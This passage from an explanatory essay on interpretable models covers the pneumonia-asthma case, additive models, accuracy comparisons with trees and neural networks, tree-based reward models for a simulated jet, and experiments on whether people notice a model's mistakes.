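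Their worry was reasonable. Years later, Caruana and his colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the same data, and it also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease, a history of chest pain or heart disease, probably for the same reason. The rule learner had no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so reading one model is an unreliable way to audit another, even when both learned from the same patients. Caruana believes the old network had learned these patterns too, but that is again an inference.

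He also points out that an insurer forecasting deaths should keep the asthma pattern, because it makes the forecast more accurate. If a hospital corrects the model before using it to decide whom to send home, accuracy on the test cases will probably fall slightly, because patients with asthma did survive more often in those records. Some of the accuracy that a readable model appears to lose may therefore come from patterns an auditor would want to remove.

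### Why the two accounts of the accuracy gap differ

The 1997 paper reports almost no difference in accuracy between the network and logistic regression, but the 2015 paper by Caruana and colleagues describes a large one, with an AUC of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing would score 0.5.

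Most of the conflict arises because the gap of 0.09 comes from a different set of pneumonia patients. On the 14,199 patients in the 1997 study, Caruana and colleagues report that the network led by about 0.02.

The remaining difference has two likely causes. First, AUC depends on how well a model ranks all the patients, while the 1997 measure covers only those the model rates safest. Two models can pick out the same safe patients but rank the very ill ones differently. Second, Caruana and colleagues describe multitask networks, which learn to predict several related things at once, whereas the network in the 1997 paper predicted only death.

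Anyone who cites this study for the accuracy lost by using a readable model should specify the patients and the measure. Any loss was too small to detect when deciding whom to treat at home, which was the decision the hospitals cared about.

### Additive models

The newer readable model was a generalised additive model. It is a useful alternative to trees, interpolation and networks when the inputs form a table. The model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

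score = b + f₁(temperature) + f₂(breathing rate)

A weighted sum is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Curves that bend let the model treat both very low and very high temperatures as dangerous.

For the nurse's nine patients, the additive model that fits best has b = 50.6 and these contributions:

| Temperature | Points | Breaths a minute | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 °C | −13.9 | 15 | −27.2 |
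| 38.5 °C | −2.2 | 25 | −3.9 |
| 40 °C | +16.1 | 35 | +31.1 |

It comes within three points of all nine scores and gets every verdict right. If we draw straight lines between the points, the patient at 39.1 °C and 29 breaths gets 50.6 + 5.1 + 10.1 ≈ 66, the same as with bilinear interpolation. The nurse can also see that breathing counts for more than fever.

She would probably also notice that the breathing curve keeps falling as breathing slows. She knows that four breaths a minute is an emergency, so she can redraw the curve to rise sharply below about eight breaths. The model could not have learned this from any of the nine labels, and the change affects only patients who breathe that slowly.

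Changing a label has wider effects than changing a curve. If the senior colleague raises the score of 45 to 55 and the builder refits the model, the corrected patient's fitted score rises from 44 to 50, which only just qualifies as "see now". The other eight patients' scores move by one or two points. An additive model also doesn't show which patients shaped a curve, so tracing a verdict back to its cases is harder than with interpolation.

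Plain additive models miss any effect that depends on two inputs together. Caruana and colleagues therefore let the program add curves for pairs of inputs, which it draws as coloured maps. Their pneumonia model had 46 single curves and ten pairs. They also applied the method to a much larger problem, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days, with 195,901 patients for training and 100,823 for testing. The AUCs were:

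| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

Boosted trees are a series of small trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. The additive model with pairs was as accurate as the unreadable ensembles, or slightly more accurate. The comparison doesn't include a neural network, but adding the network's reported lead of 0.02 over logistic regression to logistic regression's 0.843 gives about 0.86, almost the same as the additive model.

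The pneumonia curves are in log odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. One extra point multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7, which would raise a patient's risk from 10% to 23%. A temperature above 41.5 °C adds at least one point.

The researchers also found problems in the data by reading the curves. When they looked into a strange flat stretch in the heart-rate curve, they found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Whoever entered the data had treated all these rates as normal and coded them as zero.

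But people can also read too much into a curve, and an auditor who can think of a plausible explanation for every jump will find few errors. The risk from age jumped at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, perhaps because it changes people's health insurance, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. They also say the second jump may be an artefact, and suggest checking it on other data.

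Not every additive model stays readable. The hospital-return model had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 curves. For a single patient, the program can list the curves that add most to the risk, and often fewer than 100 matter. This list helps a doctor assess one prediction, but nobody is going to check all the curves before the hospital starts using the model.

Editing has limits too. Caruana warns that deleting the asthma input doesn't solve the problem, presumably because related inputs such as wheezing can take its place. He recommends keeping the input while fitting the model and changing its curve afterwards. The hospital then has to decide how much risk asthma should add. It can't estimate this from its records, because they include no patients with asthma whom doctors sent home.

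### Tests on human judgement

Few studies compare these methods on people's verdicts, and some of the older ones used weak networks. In *A Comparison of Machine Learning with Human Judgment*, Kattan, Adams and Parks (1993) gave teams of people historical data on cheque processing and plenty of time to work out rules from it. They gave the same task to two tree-building programs, including ID3, and to a neural network. On new cases, the people and both tree programs were equally accurate, and all of them beat the network. Large trees were no more accurate than small ones. The experiment tested how well people and programs could each learn the task, rather than how well a program can copy a person.

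Lafond, Roberge-Valliere and colleagues (2015) tested how well models copy people's decisions in *Linear Versus Non-Linear Policy Capturing in a Dynamic Classification Task*. They fitted models to each person's decisions in a simulated naval air-defence task that involved classifying contacts. Trees from C4.5, the successor to ID3, predicted the decisions better than logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum. People with more complicated trees also tended to take longer to respond, which suggests that the trees reflected something about how they decided. As with Goldberg's psychologists, the rules were more consistent than the people they came from. The study did not include a neural network, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a tree gives up relative to one.

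The most direct comparison is in *Assessment of the Possibility of Imitating Experts' Aesthetic Judgments*, by Gajowniczek, Bator and colleagues. Fifty people rated the attractiveness of 99 pictures of pine cabinet doors, which differed in their knots, from 1 to 5. Twelve were interior-design professionals, 12 were furniture researchers, and the rest were students and members of the public. An expert had described each picture by 16 features, such as the number of knots and whether they were symmetrical.

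The researchers fitted five kinds of model to each judge and predicted each picture from the other 98. They give the total error for every judge, from which one can work out the average error per rating:

| Method | Average error (points) | Judges for whom it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.68 | 28% |
| Support vector machine | 0.69 | 11% |
| Random forest | 0.71 | 40% |
| Single decision tree | 0.72 | 18% |
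| Nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 8% |
| Always the judge's median rating | 1.18 | not ranked |

(A support vector machine weighs a new case against selected stored ones. The percentages add up to more than 100, probably because of ties.)

Gajowniczek and colleagues conclude that the network is best, but its advantage over a single tree is only 0.04 points on a five-point scale. For the 24 professionals, the tree and the network both average 0.66, so the network's lead comes entirely from the students and the public. That could be chance, or the professionals may have applied simpler rules.

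The comparison may also slightly favour the network. The researchers tried 20 settings for each network and seven for each tree, and reported the best result on the same pictures they used to compare the settings. Trying more settings makes it more likely that one will do well by luck.

### Learning from comparisons

Experts often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to give each a score. Developers fit a predictor called a reward model to these comparisons, then use its scores to train another system. If one flight's total score is one point higher than another's, a common formula puts the chance that the expert prefers the higher-scoring flight at 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%.

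*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) compared trees and neural networks as reward models for a simulated jet. The researchers trained each model on 1,000 comparisons between flights, then used it to train an autopilot. They measured how much worse that autopilot flew than one trained on the true scores, on a scale where random flying is 100%. For following another aircraft, the typical shortfall was 12% with a tree and zero with a network. For landing, it was 5% and 1.4%.

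The comparisons came from formulas because real pilots' time would have been too expensive for so many tests, as Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) explain in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*. They want to use pilots eventually, because pilots can recognise good handling but can't always explain it. Both kinds of model in the earlier study coped with about 20% of the comparisons being wrong, which gives some reason for optimism.

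On the landing and following tasks, the trees were better than the networks at predicting which flight the formula ranked higher, but the autopilots trained on the trees flew worse. A builder who uses a predictor to train another system should therefore test that system too, because matching the expert's verdicts more often doesn't guarantee a better result.

The trees had about 20 leaves, few enough for an auditor to check. In one task, the jet had to chase another aircraft while staying above an altitude of 50. The best tree for that task had learned the altitude limit but not the ideal distance of 20, since none of its splits used a distance threshold below 43. It also had one leaf with a suspiciously high score, which the researchers traced to a single moment in one flight. To explain the altitude limit, they found 49 comparisons between a flight that broke it and one that stayed in the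 neighbouring safe region. The formula had ranked the safe flight higher in all 49. Both the source of an error like the high score and the evidence for the limit would have been much harder to find in a network.

*Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) explores decision trees that, like neural networks, can learn by gradient descent and take raw pixels as input. Bewley and colleagues avoided such trees because each question in them combines many inputs, which makes the question much harder to read.

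### Does Rudin's claim hold?

Rudin's claim is about readable models in general, applied to tables of meaningful inputs, so a single weak tree doesn't refute it. The pneumonia and hospital-return results support her claim, and the furniture ratings mostly do too. In a broader test, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 tables of data and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

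Single trees have a weaker record. On the collision-avoidance table, they needed far more space than a network to match its accuracy, even though every input had a clear meaning. The correct turn depended on several inputs at once, a relationship that small trees and sums of separate curves represent poorly.

The "tree-based models" that succeed on tabular data are usually boosted ensembles of hundreds of trees, which nobody can read, so their success isn't evidence for readable trees. TabArena, a 2025 benchmark of 51 datasets, found that these ensembles were still strong, but that neural networks had caught up when given enough computing time and combined with one another. Pretrained networks did especially well on small datasets, and combining different kinds of model did better still. The most accurate predictor for tabular data is therefore often unreadable, but its lead over a good additive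 model may be small, and a hospital has to measure that lead on its own cases.

Most of the benchmark labels are not expert verdicts, so the benchmarks don't show how large the advantage would be in predicting a triage nurse's judgement. If nurses often disagree about the same patient, a half-point advantage in accuracy may mean very little.

For images, sound and text, neural networks are much more accurate than readable predictors that work on the raw input. This was already true of a network on Breiman's handwritten digits. The furniture study avoided the problem by having an expert first turn each picture into 16 features. That worked for knots in pine, but it would be much harder for an essay or a person's voice.

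### Whether people notice the mistakes

Many experiments test whether people can follow a model, but not whether they notice when it is wrong. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) showed people the same kinds of decision in the form of tables, trees, if-then rules or rules containing weighted sums, and asked questions about them. People answered most accurately, quickly and confidently with the tables, so someone who has built a small tree should consider printing it as a table.

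Lage and colleagues (2019) varied the complexity of sets of if-then rules and asked people to work out the model's answer, check a proposed answer, or judge whether changing an input would change the answer. More complex rules took people longer, especially when the rules defined new concepts to keep in mind. A rule such as "see now if the patient is unstable", with "unstable" defined elsewhere, may therefore be slower to check than a longer rule that includes the definition.

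Neither experiment required people to decide whether the model's answer was right. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested that judgement in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that was a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

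In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and were then tested on 12 more. The last two were unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. The participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they were no more likely than the others to follow it when it was right. Following it would have helped them, because the model was generally more accurate than they were. On the unusual apartments, people who could see a model's weights corrected its mistakes less than people who couldn't. The researchers repeated the experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels and got much the same result.

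The next two experiments suggest why. In the third, people gave their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people also saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra detail overloaded people, so they overlooked the odd number of bathrooms. The researchers looked back at the first two experiments and found that people who saw all eight weights had done worst overall.

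The participants were members of the public, and an estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms anyway. The participants were also pricing one apartment after another, whereas the pneumonia team was checking its model for faults before anyone used it. A nurse with a queue of patients is in a similar position to the participants, with less time to object than a doctor who reads "asthma lowers the risk" in a meeting. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against relying on readability to catch errors during use, but they don't show that reading a model beforehand is useless.

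Expertise doesn't fully protect people from a model's errors either. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and asked for the cause. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. When they also saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI model, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Adding heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used reduced the fall to 9.1 points, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The heat maps were post-hoc explanations of an unreadable model. A good decision tree might have helped more, but Jabbour and colleagues didn't test one.

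The apartment experiments suggest two simple precautions for the triage nurse. She could enter her own score before seeing the predictor's, and the software could flag patients who are unlike the labelled cases. A hospital can also measure whether its staff catch errors by putting some wrong verdicts into a set of practice cases, showing half the nurses the tree and the other half only its verdicts, and counting how many of the mistakes each group corrects.
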